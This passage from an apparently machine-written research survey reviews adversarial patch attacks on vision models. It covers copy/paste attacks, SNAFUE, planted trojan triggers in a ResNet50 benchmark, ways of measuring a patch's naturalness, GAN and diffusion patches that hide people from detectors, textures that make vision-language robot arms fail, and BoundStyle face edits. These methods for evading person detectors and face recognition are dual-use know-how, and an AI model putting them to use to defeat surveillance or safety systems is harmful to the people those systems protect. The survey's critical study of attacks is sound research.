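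For a physical test, they made 100 more patches with the full method, printed the ten most effective and photographed each one beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The model had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. Across the 90 photographs, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, a drop of less than half from the digital result. The standard deviation was 0.318, about as large as the mean, so the patches probably worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. A typical patch would presumably do worse than these ten.

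### The bee and the traffic light

The generated patches that made the model label bees as flies contained coloured circles. The model may have learned to treat a bee with colourful balls as a fly. But the error might instead come from a finer pattern in the patch that nobody can describe, in which case the circles would be incidental.

Casper and colleagues tested their interpretation by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The model had been 55% confident that the original showed a bee. As they had predicted, it mistook the new image for a fly, with 97% confidence. The traffic light did not come from the search, and nobody had optimised it to mislead the model, so it could not contain a hidden pattern of that kind.

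They call this a copy/paste attack. In another example, pasting a blue object into photographs of Indian elephants made the model label them as African elephants. They also generated images that, on their own, most strongly activated the "fly" and "African elephant" outputs. These images showed little sign of traffic lights and no extra blue, so the associations may depend on what else is in the picture.

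However, the examples are hand-picked. For the attacks on bees and elephants, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for each attack, then showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted picture had raised the model's confidence most. If any arbitrary picture had a 10% chance of producing six equally striking results, the probability that at least one of ten pictures would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This would be true even if the generated patches had provided no useful information. Pasting in the same number of randomly chosen objects would have shown how much the patches helped.

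The traffic light also has a dark case and straight edges, so its success does not prove that the circles caused the error. Plain coloured discs would have tested that better. The bee was a fairly easy target because it looks like a fly and the model's initial confidence in the bee label was only 55%. Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept.

### Automating the search for natural pictures

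Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, took the human out of the search. Their method, SNAFUE, looks for natural pictures that affect the model in the same way as generated patches:

1. Use BigGAN to make 30 patches that turn a source class, such as "envelope", into a target class, such as "carton". Keep the ten most effective.
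2. Run these patches and about 265,000 natural pictures through the target model, and record the features it computes just before its final layer.
3. Select the 300 natural pictures whose features are most similar to those of a generated patch. Exclude any picture for which the target class is among the model's top ten answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the model's confidence in the target class most.

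In the third step, the method gives more weight to features that the generated patches share. If a feature has mean m and standard deviation s across the patches, its weight is 1 − s/m, or zero if that is negative. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.75, and a standard deviation of 3 gives zero.

SNAFUE found pictures that reproduced all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. It also found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope made a classifier label it a carton, perhaps because the training photographs often showed cats in boxes. Pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles, and pictures of black and white birds made it label other objects as killer whales.

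The researchers then attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, targeting the five classes the model most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural pictures that SNAFUE selected, 6.9% succeeded on at least half of the source photographs. When the researchers applied the same screening to pieces cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% succeeded, but SNAFUE's pictures had to mislead the model without resembling that class, which is harder.

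Screening 300 random natural pictures would have been a more useful control for showing how much the BigGAN patches contributed. They may not have contributed much, since screening more natural pictures improved the results, while increasing the number of generated patches from 4 to 64 made little difference. Casper and colleagues suggest that the generated patches were largely redundant.

The method also worked poorly when the two classes had little in common. In 100 attacks meant to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, the generated patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did. In these cases, the features people can describe in a generated patch may account for only a small part of its effect.

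### Can people find a planted flaw?

Such findings are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a real model's mistaken associations. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore planted 12 associations, called trojans, in a ResNet50 by altering its training data. Four were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley face, and four by a style applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur. The other four were triggered by an ordinary object. For example, the model tended to label any image containing a fork as a cicada.

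They gave each of nine tools the task of producing ten pictures that would reveal each trigger. For each tool, 100 people then tried to choose the correct trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The table averages their success over the four trojans of each type:

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, changes to internal layers | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
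| BigGAN, retrained weights | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Best feature visualisation | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-optimised patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates one of a model's outputs or internal units. The best version generated its images with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, rather than with a GAN.

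The tools that used BigGAN had a large advantage on objects, but not on patches. BigGAN was trained on photographs of objects, so it can probably generate a fork or a sandwich more easily than a cartoon face. The object trojans were also the weakest of the three types, changing the label only 31% to 43% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the planted patches, so a stronger association was not necessarily easier to find.

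Results for individual trojans varied widely. With the retrained BigGAN, everyone identified the sandwich, but only 1% identified the fork, far below chance. With just four trojans of each type, small differences between the tools mean little. Casper and colleagues add that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so flaws in real models may be harder to find.

They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. These tools had an advantage because they were given images that contained the trigger. Only one consistently beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger.

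### The 2024 contest

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to beat the 49% record. The winning entry, which also retrained BigGAN's weights, set a new record. An entry that used a diffusion model came second, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Its method recovers a rough trigger, uses a second model to describe the trigger in words, and then redraws it with the diffusion model (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026).

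Entrants could also try to identify four secret object triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. A GAN was helpful for this but not necessary. The winning BigGAN entry found all four, but so did TextCAVs, which measures how sensitive the model is to a list of words and generates no images. The diffusion entry and one that optimised pixels directly each found three, and SNAFUE found one.

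Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered model with an ordinary one, but a developer looking for mistaken associations in a new model may have no clean copy to compare it with. None of the entries, including these two, succeeded on the style trojans.

### Newer tools

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, present Detect, a tool that generates an image with a GAN, StyleGAN2. In StyleGAN2, 9,088 numbers control the image's style, and each tends to affect one visible feature, such as glasses or eyebrows. Detect uses gradients to select the numbers that most affect the target model's score, shifts each one separately, and keeps those that lower the score by more than 40%. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after the change and classifies the altered feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

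Suppose a model's score for "glasses" falls from 5 to 2.5 when only the eyebrows change. The drop of 2.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and eyebrows are irrelevant to the task, so Detect reports a mistaken association. Chen and colleagues tested glasses classifiers that were over 99% accurate on ordinary photographs, but changing the eyebrows, expression or sunlight sometimes reversed a classifier's prediction. The convolutional models tended to rely on local details, while the transformers tended to rely on conditions across the whole image.

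Detect does not include a check like the traffic-light test. StyleGAN2's numbers do not separate features perfectly, so an edit that appears to change only the eyebrows may also change something less visible. A developer would still need real photographs to confirm the cause.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image model in place of the GAN. An agent that runs on a language model forms a hypothesis, for example that the target model recognises teachers by their classrooms. It then generates pictures of teachers in classrooms and elsewhere, and compares the target model's scores. If the difference is too small, the agent revises the hypothesis and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

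The agent concluded that CLIP, a widely used image and text model, relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Testing each hypothesis on new sets of images avoids much of the hand-picking in the traffic-light experiment.

Li and colleagues also built 130 models with known associations to test the agent. Each model combines an object detector with a rule that lowers the detector's score when a second detector does not find a chosen attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. Because these associations are outside the object detector's own weights, an agent that finds them may not find associations that a network has learned in training.

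## Whether looking natural weakens a patch

The dog images that Hu and colleagues generated with BigGAN hid people from detectors less well than the garish patch of Thys and colleagues. Hu and colleagues argue that looking natural makes any patch less effective. Testing this requires measuring both naturalness and effectiveness, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure naturalness.

### How researchers measure naturalness

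In the simplest method, a vote, each participant says whether a patch looks natural, and the score is the share who say yes. In a ranking, participants order several patches by how natural they look. This can reveal small differences, but one patch comes first even if all of them look strange.

In a spot-the-fake test, like the one for Song and colleagues' digits, participants try to tell an altered image from a real one. *IAP* (2025), which introduces a nearly invisible patch, describes such a test with 28 people who had a background in machine learning. For each pair of images, they could pick one as altered or say that both looked clean or both looked altered. They picked out the new patch in 4.2% of pairs and a rival method's patch in 94.5%. This measures only whether people can see a patch. They might notice a doodle on a road sign every time without being bothered by it.

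Automated scores are easier to collect, but they measure naturalness imperfectly. Casper and colleagues used a second classifier's confidence about what a patch showed, but a recognisable crane can still look out of place. *BadPatch* (2024) used a language model to describe a reference picture, then measured how well the patch matched the description, but a badly drawn dog can still match the word "dog". *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured the jump in colour across the patch's edge and the total variation inside it. Total variation penalises fine detail, so a sharp photograph of fur scores worse than a plain grey square, which gets a perfect score.

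Other scores compare whole collections of images. Fréchet inception distance is one, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is another. If k measures the similarity of two images, x and x′ are patches, and y and y′ are ordinary pictures, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 between two patches, 0.6 between two ordinary pictures, and 0.5 between a patch and an ordinary picture. The score is then 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. It would be close to zero if the patches were typical of the ordinary pictures. Because the score compares whole collections, one garish patch among a hundred hardly changes it. A hundred flawless pictures of dogs would also score badly against a varied set of photographs, because they lack its variety.

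Most of these measures also don't distinguish between a realistic picture and an unremarkable one. A realistic photograph of a dog is ordinary on a T-shirt but odd on a stop sign, and many people wear abstract prints that depict nothing real. To find out whether a patch attracts attention, researchers would have to show people a street scene containing it without warning them and ask afterwards whether anything looked odd, which none of the studies in this section did.

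### The two surveys by Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues held two votes, each with its own 24 participants. In the first, people saw three of the team's patches and 12 patches from two rival groups, in random order. In the second, they saw six of the team's patches and six real pictures. The paper gives these scores as examples:

| Survey | Picture | Voted natural | Votes out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
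| First | Patch from Thys and colleagues | 8.3% | 2 |
| | Patch from Wu, Lim and colleagues (2020) | 50.0% | 12 |
| | GAN patch | 66.7% | 16 |
| | Another GAN patch | 75.0% | 18 |
| Second | Real photograph of a dog | 100.0% | 24 |
| | GAN patch | 62.5% | 15 |

The GAN patches clearly looked more natural than the one from Thys and colleagues. Their lead over the other rival was only four to six votes, which is weak evidence with so few people and patches. In the second survey, they still looked much less natural than a real photograph, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the limits of GANs at the time. Participants voted on the patches, not on people wearing them, so neither survey shows whether the shirts would have attracted attention.

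### A benchmark of human ratings

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 physical attacks. Twenty of the papers presenting these attacks described them as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

The team therefore built a benchmark called PAN, with 2,688 simulated images of a car. The car was clean, had harmless painted decoration, or carried one of five published attacks, none of which used a GAN. Participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a camera tracked their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. At least ten of the 126 participants rated each image. Because participants saw the whole car in a scene, the study comes closer than Hu and colleagues' vote to testing whether a pattern suits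 its surroundings.

The most natural attack had an average rating of 2.77. The clean car averaged 3.93, more than a point below the maximum, perhaps because the images came from a simulator. Viewing conditions affected ratings more than the choice of picture did. Changing the distance, angle or light raised an attack's rating by up to 34.73%, while replacing the picture it imitated with a cat, the most natural option, raised it by at most 8.09%. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall but less natural from ten metres away, so testing only one view can give a misleading ranking.

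Li and colleagues also compared automated scores with the human ratings. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the score puts images in the same order as people do and 0 means no relationship. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. GIQA is a score designed for GAN images, and the table shows the better of its two versions:

| Score | Simulated images | Real photographs |
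|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| GIQA | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Li and colleagues' own model | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Their model learned from the benchmark's ratings and gaze data, so its lead on the simulated images is unsurprising. It does worse on photographs, which shows that it can't replace human raters either. Li and colleagues suggest that the older scores fail because they rely on fixed networks, which adversarial patterns can mislead. The same problem would affect any score based on a network's features, including one that measures how well a patch matches a description. Their explanation does not account for SSIM's weakness, since SSIM uses no network.

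They advise against using SSIM and LPIPS to judge physical attacks, but researchers still use both. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), for example, supports its claim of stealth with an SSIM of 0.9745 and an LPIPS of 0.0648. PAN seems to have no direct successor, and researchers mostly run small surveys of their own. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked both people and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to rate how natural altered logos looked. Both preferred the new logos to rival patches, but this agreement doesn't show that people and the model would notice the same things on a street.

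### The argument that a trade-off is inevitable

Hu and colleagues' argument has three premises:

1. A patch works by creating a distortion to which the detector responds strongly, although it should not.
2. Training on large datasets has taught detectors to ignore most distortions that occur naturally.
3. The more natural a patch looks, the closer it is to the distortions that detectors ignore.

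They conclude that a more natural patch must be a weaker one.

The word "most" in the second premise allows exceptions. An attacker needs only one natural picture that the detector fails to ignore, and the search is designed to find it. Doan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Since ordinary photographs sometimes mislead even very accurate classifiers, they expected some natural-looking patches to do the same, and they searched for ones that look like flowers. Such photographs are not hard to collect. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes a set of 7,500 unaltered images on which several models consistently fail, although people get about 90% of them right. The researchers selected these images for their difficulty, so the set shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

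The third premise uses "natural" in two senses. The distortions that a person detector learns to ignore, such as shadows, creases and patterned shirts, are natural in that they occur in ordinary photographs of people. A dog generated by BigGAN is natural in that it looks like a photograph of a dog, but that does not make a large dog's face in the middle of someone's chest common in the training data. Detectors such as YOLO also learn "dog" as a separate class, so they are trained to respond to dogs rather than ignore them.

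*CNCA* (2024), which is about camouflage that hides vehicles, gives a simpler argument, which applies equally to AdvGAN's discriminator: requiring a natural look leaves fewer patterns to choose from. If N is the set of natural-looking patches and P is the set of all patches, then

min over p in N of mAP(p) ≥ min over p in P of mAP(p)

The inequality is correct because every patch in N is also in P. But the same would be true of any restriction, such as a rule against using red, and the two sides can be equal. The inequality also compares the best patches that exist, whereas an attacker has only the best patch that a search finds. It applies to one detector and one set of images at a time, and a restriction can improve transfer to other models, as the face generator did for Xiao and colleagues. The inequality therefore rules out a benefit from naturalness only for an attacker with a perfect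 search and full access to the target.

Ji and colleagues also call the trade-off inherent, but just before that they cite evidence that generative models improve both realism and robustness, which if anything suggests the opposite.

### What attackers gain by giving up realism

Hu and colleagues tested their claim with five patches whose latent codes had different maximum values. Ten people ranked the patches by naturalness. As the maximum rose, the patches looked less natural and the detector's mAP fell, so the attack grew stronger.

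This is better evidence for the argument from fewer choices than for the one about what detectors ignore. A higher limit lets the search reach more patches, which should help even if the detector had learned nothing about natural distortions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could search a generator of abstract patterns with the same number of latent values and the same limit. If the dog patches still did worse, their naturalness would be the likelier cause.

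The experiment also has little bearing on the patches in the main results, because the default limit of 50 hardly restricted codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. Those patches still looked like dogs, which suggests that most of their realism came from the generator and its class label. Tight clipping also can't explain why they were weaker than the pixel-optimised patch.

The results of Liu and colleagues show how the cost can vary along the way. They let PS-GAN's patches depart further and further from the original doodles:

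| Patch on the traffic sign | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original doodle | 85.6% |
| Least distorted adversarial patch | 12.5% |
| More distorted | 10.9% |
| More distorted again | 7.8% |
| Most distorted | 1.5% |

The first adversarial version accounts for 73 of the 84 points lost, and allowing much more distortion added only 11. On the ImageNet classes, limiting distortion weakened the attack more, with accuracy at 25.0% under the strict limit and 4.7% under the loose one.

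The smaller differences in accuracy may not mean much. All the accuracies for adversarial patches are multiples of 1/64, to within rounding, so they could come from a single batch of 64 images. In that case, 12.5% is eight images and 1.5% is one. Also, nobody rated the patches for naturalness. Liu and colleagues measured distance from the doodle, and a patch could in principle move far from it by becoming a different doodle.

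*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates damage to road signs, shows why that distinction matters. It reports that heavier damage misleads classifiers more often and lowers the sign's SSIM with the clean original, which it treats as a loss of realism. But a badly weathered sign still looks natural, and in a study with 32 participants the damaged signs scored nearly as well as real ones.

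An attacker can also keep a patch looking natural and make it larger to compensate, as Doan and colleagues did with flower patches several times larger than their unnatural ones. On a shirt, a larger print may be only a small disadvantage to the attacker.

### Natural-looking patches that beat their rivals

A fair test would change only the requirement to look natural and keep the target model, patch size, images, loss and search effort the same. Most of the apparent counterexamples do not meet this standard.

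With the loose limit, PS-GAN cut the traffic-sign classifier's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 3.1% for the method of Karmon and colleagues and 4.7% for that of Brown and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had loosened the limit because the other two methods had none, but the resulting patches largely lost their natural look. With the strict limit, PS-GAN reduced accuracy less than either of the other methods.

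*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* describes Doan and colleagues' attack as up to three times as successful as Karmon and colleagues' patches. Doan and colleagues claim their advantage of up to 44% over earlier attacks for small patches that no longer look natural. If both figures describe the same patches, they support the idea that looking natural weakens a patch. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, the plain pixel method ranked last of seven, but their selection rule may have removed its strongest patches.

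Lapid and colleagues came closer to a fair test by running gradient attacks on both pixels and latent codes against five person detectors. The pixel patches were clearly stronger on three detectors, the latent patches were clearly stronger on one, and the two were almost equal on the fifth.

The strongest counterexample comes from robotics. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, attacked models that take camera images and a written instruction and control a robot arm. They used a diffusion model to generate natural-looking textures, for something like a tablecloth, and searched for ones that made the robot fail. In the simulation, they put every method's texture in the same part of the image. They counted how often a task failed with the texture after succeeding without it, and they also reported the overall success rate. The last column below averages their eight combinations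 of model and task set:

| Texture | Failures among tasks that had succeeded | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | – | 84.2% |
| Random natural texture | 19.7% | 79.2% |
| Best optimised patch | 44.7% | 52.5% |
| Searched natural texture | 57.9% | 40.0% |

The middle column overstates the harm, because these robots sometimes fail on a second attempt anyway. In one combination, six of the 18 previously successful tasks failed with random natural textures, but eight of the 12 previously failed tasks succeeded. The last column is a better guide. Ordinary natural textures lower the success rate by about five points, while searched ones lower it by 44. Hu and colleagues' second premise therefore looks roughly right for these models, since most natural textures barely affect them. Their conclusion still fails, because the search found natural textures that cause many more failures.

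Xia and colleagues' patches probably won because of a better search, and the result does not show that naturalness made the attack stronger. Their search started from promising candidates found by an earlier search and used feedback from the robot's behaviour, while the rival patches came from methods with other objectives. When Xia and colleagues searched the same diffusion model with two simpler methods, the textures caused failures only 31.7% and 33.8% of the time, less often than the optimised patches. The better search might have found even stronger patches among unrestricted pixels.

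The search also made the textures somewhat less realistic. Their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from ordinary photographs was 0.385, compared with 0.159 for random natural textures and between 0.594 and 0.680 for the optimised patches. An anomaly detector that Xia and colleagues had set to flag about 5% of clean scenes flagged 45% of scenes with the searched textures and nearly all of those with the optimised patches. No people rated the textures.

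Zhang and colleagues' logos beat rival attacks by a wider margin. They were designed to make a vision-language model give the same chosen label to a visible-light image and an infrared one. They succeeded 29.1% to 90.0% of the time on four datasets, and no rival exceeded 10.0%. But most of the rivals were adapted from attacks on object detectors, and the logos already pictured the chosen label. Ferrari's logo, a horse, was meant to be labelled "horse", and Evernote's, an elephant, was meant to be labelled "elephant". A recognisable picture helps this attack work, whereas an attacker has no obvious picture to use against a person detector.

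### Pixel-optimised patches in 2026

For hiding people, unrestricted pixels still have the advantage. Yan and colleagues compared their pixel-based patch, TriPatch, with earlier ones in April 2026. T-SEA is another pixel-based method. The table gives mAP in per cent, so lower numbers again mean stronger attacks:

| Detector | Thys and colleagues | T-SEA | Hu and colleagues (GAN) | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
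| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 1.73 | 12.06 | 0.89 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 14.17 | 34.93 | 11.98 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 4.28 | 10.02 | 2.15 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 23.08 | 22.63 | 18.87 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 8.76 | 19.83 | 6.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 31.16 | 42.47 | 28.40 |

TriPatch beats the GAN patch on every detector, by 4 to 23 points, so the attack strength lost by looking natural varies widely. On YOLOv4, the GAN patch slightly outperforms T-SEA. It trails the original patch of Thys and colleagues by about three points or less on three of the six detectors. That gap depends on who ran the test, since Hu and colleagues had measured the same patch at 12.89% on YOLOv4 rather than 19.67%.

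How an attacker makes a patch look natural also affects how well it works. UPC, one of the attacks in the PAN benchmark, keeps its pattern close to a chosen natural image. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it left Faster R-CNN, the detector it was made for, with a score of 61.87%, so it worked no better than a plain grey rectangle. The GAN patch made against the same detector lowered the score to 42.47%.

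Yan and colleagues name naturalness as a remaining weakness of TriPatch and suggest disguising later patches as common patterns. Their loss does include a term for appearance:

(μ − 0.5)² + max(0, σ_min − σ) + λ · ‖∇p‖²

Here μ is the patch's average pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, σ is the spread of those values, and ∇p measures the change between neighbouring pixels. The term favours a patch of medium brightness with some variation and no sharp edges. Soft blotches of colour that depict nothing can satisfy it, as they can total variation. Yan and colleagues report no naturalness ratings, so the size of the remaining gap in appearance is unknown.

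## GANs compared with diffusion models

A better image generator might make natural-looking patches stronger or more convincing, and since 2023 many attackers have replaced GANs with diffusion models.

### Repeated denoising

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its developers mix random noise ε into a training image x₀ and train a network to predict that noise from the result:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

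The number aₜ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step t rises, so the last xₜ is almost pure noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, and solves the equation for x₀. Suppose aₜ = 0.64 and a noisy pixel has the value 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575. Early estimates are poor, so the model adds back slightly less noise than before and repeats the process, often 20 to 50 times. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, does this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

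A GAN generates an image in one pass, so an attacker's gradient goes back through the generator once. In a diffusion model, the gradient has to go back through the network at every denoising step, which requires storing each step's intermediate results. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, add that randomness in the steps makes the gradient less stable as the number of steps grows.

Attackers therefore take shortcuts. Xue and colleagues denoise part of the way without recording gradients, then estimate the finished image in one step. *BadPatch* runs 25 denoising steps but leaves the network out of the gradient calculation. The remaining terms are constants that multiply to a single number, so the attack computes the gradient for the finished latent code, rescales it, and applies it to the noisy code. This ignores how changing the noisy code affects the network's denoising.

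### Patches that hide people

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) presented the first patches made with diffusion models to attack object detectors. The method starts by generating a picture from a prompt such as "dog". In each round, it adds noise to the picture until it is halfway to pure noise, then removes the noise in three steps. It pastes the result onto people in photographs and uses the detector's gradient to update the picture. Adding too little noise gives results similar to those of earlier latent searches, while adding too much makes the gradient vanish.

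In *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (December 2023) trained their own diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats. (The lead author is not the Chen of the Detect paper.) They then searched for the starting noise that produced the most effective cat patch, penalizing noise that strayed from the standard normal distribution used in training.

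Both groups compared their patches with the GAN patches of Hu and colleagues. The table gives mAP in per cent for patches made and tested on the same detector, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks:

| Detector | GAN, Hu and colleagues | Diffusion, Chen and colleagues | Diffusion, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 11.73 | 11.62 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 31.96 | 28.53 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 13.36 | 8.31 |
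| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 26.34 | 14.47 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 15.48 | 8.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | – | 37.81 |

The cat patches beat the GAN on two of five detectors, although Chen and colleagues give 19.34% for YOLOv4 elsewhere in the same paper, which would make it three of five. Their latent code has 81,920 numbers, compared with BigGAN's 120, so a small latent space is probably not the only thing that limits how well natural-looking patches work.

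The diffusion patches of Lin and colleagues beat the GAN patches on all six detectors, but by less than half a point on two of them. They did not transfer better. Averaged over nine detectors, mAP was 38.35% with a diffusion patch made against YOLOv4-tiny and 36.99% with a GAN patch made against the same detector. Unoptimised generated pictures left it at 66.21%. The pixel-optimised patch of Thys and colleagues, made against YOLOv2 alone, lowered mAP further than any of these, to 19.86%.

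*BadPatch* provides a third comparison, on newer detectors as well as old ones, and reports the share of attacks that succeed. All three patches below were made against YOLOv4-tiny. The last column is the average of the published results for the other ten detectors:

| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | Ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| BadPatch's starting picture | 36.9% | 25.7% |
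| Lin and colleagues | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| GAN, Hu and colleagues | 78.9% | 36.3% |
| BadPatch | 79.1% | 38.1% |

Here the GAN patch beats the older diffusion method and almost ties with the newer one, BadPatch. BadPatch needed a second round of optimisation to reach this result. It succeeded 75.5% of the time after the first round, and the second made the patch look less like its subject. A diffusion model therefore does not reliably make a stronger patch than a GAN does.

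The evidence on appearance is more favourable to diffusion. Lin and colleagues asked 114 people whether patches looked natural. Their own diffusion patch got 69.29% of the votes, the GAN patch got 14.03% and the patch of Thys and colleagues got 2.63%. These percentages match 79, 16 and 3 people, which suggests that the survey used only one patch per method. The GAN score is far below the 62.5% to 75.0% in Hu and colleagues' own surveys. Lin and colleagues first showed participants examples of what counted as a natural patch, which may have made them stricter.

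In a direct comparison, participants saw a GAN patch and a diffusion patch made against the same detector. Between 64.0% and 93.0% of them, depending on the detector, chose the diffusion patch as more natural. Chen and colleagues report a naturalness score of 87.3% for their cat patches, from a survey of 30 people. They also found that the detector labelled the printed patch as a cat but did not recognise the GAN's dog patches as dogs.

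### BoundStyle, a fast face edit with a GAN

For face edits, the closest comparison comes from Shapira and colleagues, who developed BoundStyle because existing attacks were too slow to use in training a defence. The attacker has a photograph x of someone whose other photograph, xₑ, is enrolled in a face-recognition system, and wants the system to stop matching the two. The attack works as follows:

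1. Find a latent code l from which StyleGAN3 reproduces x. An encoder network gives a first guess, and gradient descent refines it.
2. Adjust the generator's weights slightly so that the code reproduces x almost exactly. This step, called pivotal tuning, recovers details that inversion alone would lose.
3. Add a small random change δ to the code.
4. Generate the face G(l + δ), crop it and compute the similarity between its embedding and that of xₑ.
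5. Move δ in the direction that lowers the similarity.
6. If the length of δ exceeds a limit β, shrink it back to β. Return to step 4, for 30 rounds in all.

With g as the gradient of the similarity, step 5 is

δ ← δ − α · g / ‖g‖∞

For example, suppose a code has two entries, with β = α = 1, δ = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.2, −0.4). Dividing g by the size of its largest entry gives (0.5, −1), and subtracting this from δ gives (0.1, 1.8). The result has length of about 1.80, which exceeds β, so step 6 shrinks it to about (0.06, 1.00). Shapira and colleagues set α equal to β, which makes each step at least as long as the radius of the permitted region, so most steps probably overshoot and end on its edge.

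Shapira and colleagues compared BoundStyle with DiffPrivate, which Le and Carlsson (2025) designed to protect the privacy of people who post photographs online. DiffPrivate has one mode that edits named attributes and another that makes subtler changes with Stable Diffusion. Shapira and colleagues' description matches the second mode, which adds noise to the compressed photograph in a way that denoising can reverse, and tunes the model's response to an empty prompt until the reversal is accurate. It then changes the noisy compressed photograph to mislead a face-recognition model. A map of which areas correspond to the prompt "a person" confines the changes to the face, and a further loss preserves the photograph's structure.

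BoundStyle and DiffPrivate were compared on seven face-recognition models, using 372 pairs of photographs from two collections, LFW and VGG-Face. The threshold for a match was set so that one in 100 pairs showing different people would be accepted. On the same hardware, BoundStyle took 8.3 seconds per image and DiffPrivate took 79.1. When each method was limited to six seconds, one model was still 98.6% accurate on LFW against DiffPrivate, but only 50.9% accurate against BoundStyle.

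BoundStyle's time seems to exclude the first two steps of the attack. Shapira and colleagues report that inverting and tuning their training set of 52,269 pairs took about nine days on one graphics processor, or about 15 seconds per pair. Adding those 15 seconds would reduce BoundStyle's speed advantage over DiffPrivate from about nine times to about three, if DiffPrivate's figure already includes its own inversion.

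### Does the edited face still show the same person?

At their largest limits, BoundStyle cut the average accuracy of the seven models from over 99% to about 46% on LFW, and DiffPrivate cut it to about 35.5%. On VGG-Face the figures were about 37% and 16%. But both attacks also changed the faces enough to confuse people. Shapira and colleagues showed 181 participants pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The table compares their answers on same-person pairs with the accuracy of one of the models, a ResNet:

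| Attack | Limit | ResNet, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 100.0% | about 85% |
| BoundStyle | 1 | 93.5% | 84.0% | 64.8% |
| | 1.5 | 83.8% | 72.4% | 57.3% |
| | 2 | 70.8% | 59.6% | 48.2% |
| | 3 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 33.2% |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 98.6% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| | 3 | 93.5% | 51.0% | 67.2% |
| | 4 | 71.8% | 30.3% | 54.9% |
| | 5 | 41.7% | 22.6% | 54.5% |
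| | 6 | 33.8% | 17.4% | 47.0% |

At every limit tested, the model recognised the faces edited by BoundStyle more often than people did. If human judgement decides the true label, many of these images are not adversarial examples, because they no longer look like the same person. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the drop in human accuracy and describe the largest limits as stress tests. But even at BoundStyle's smallest limit, participants failed to match more than a third of the pairs. The edits did not cause all of these failures, since people make mistakes when comparing strangers' faces and missed about 15% of the unedited pairs.

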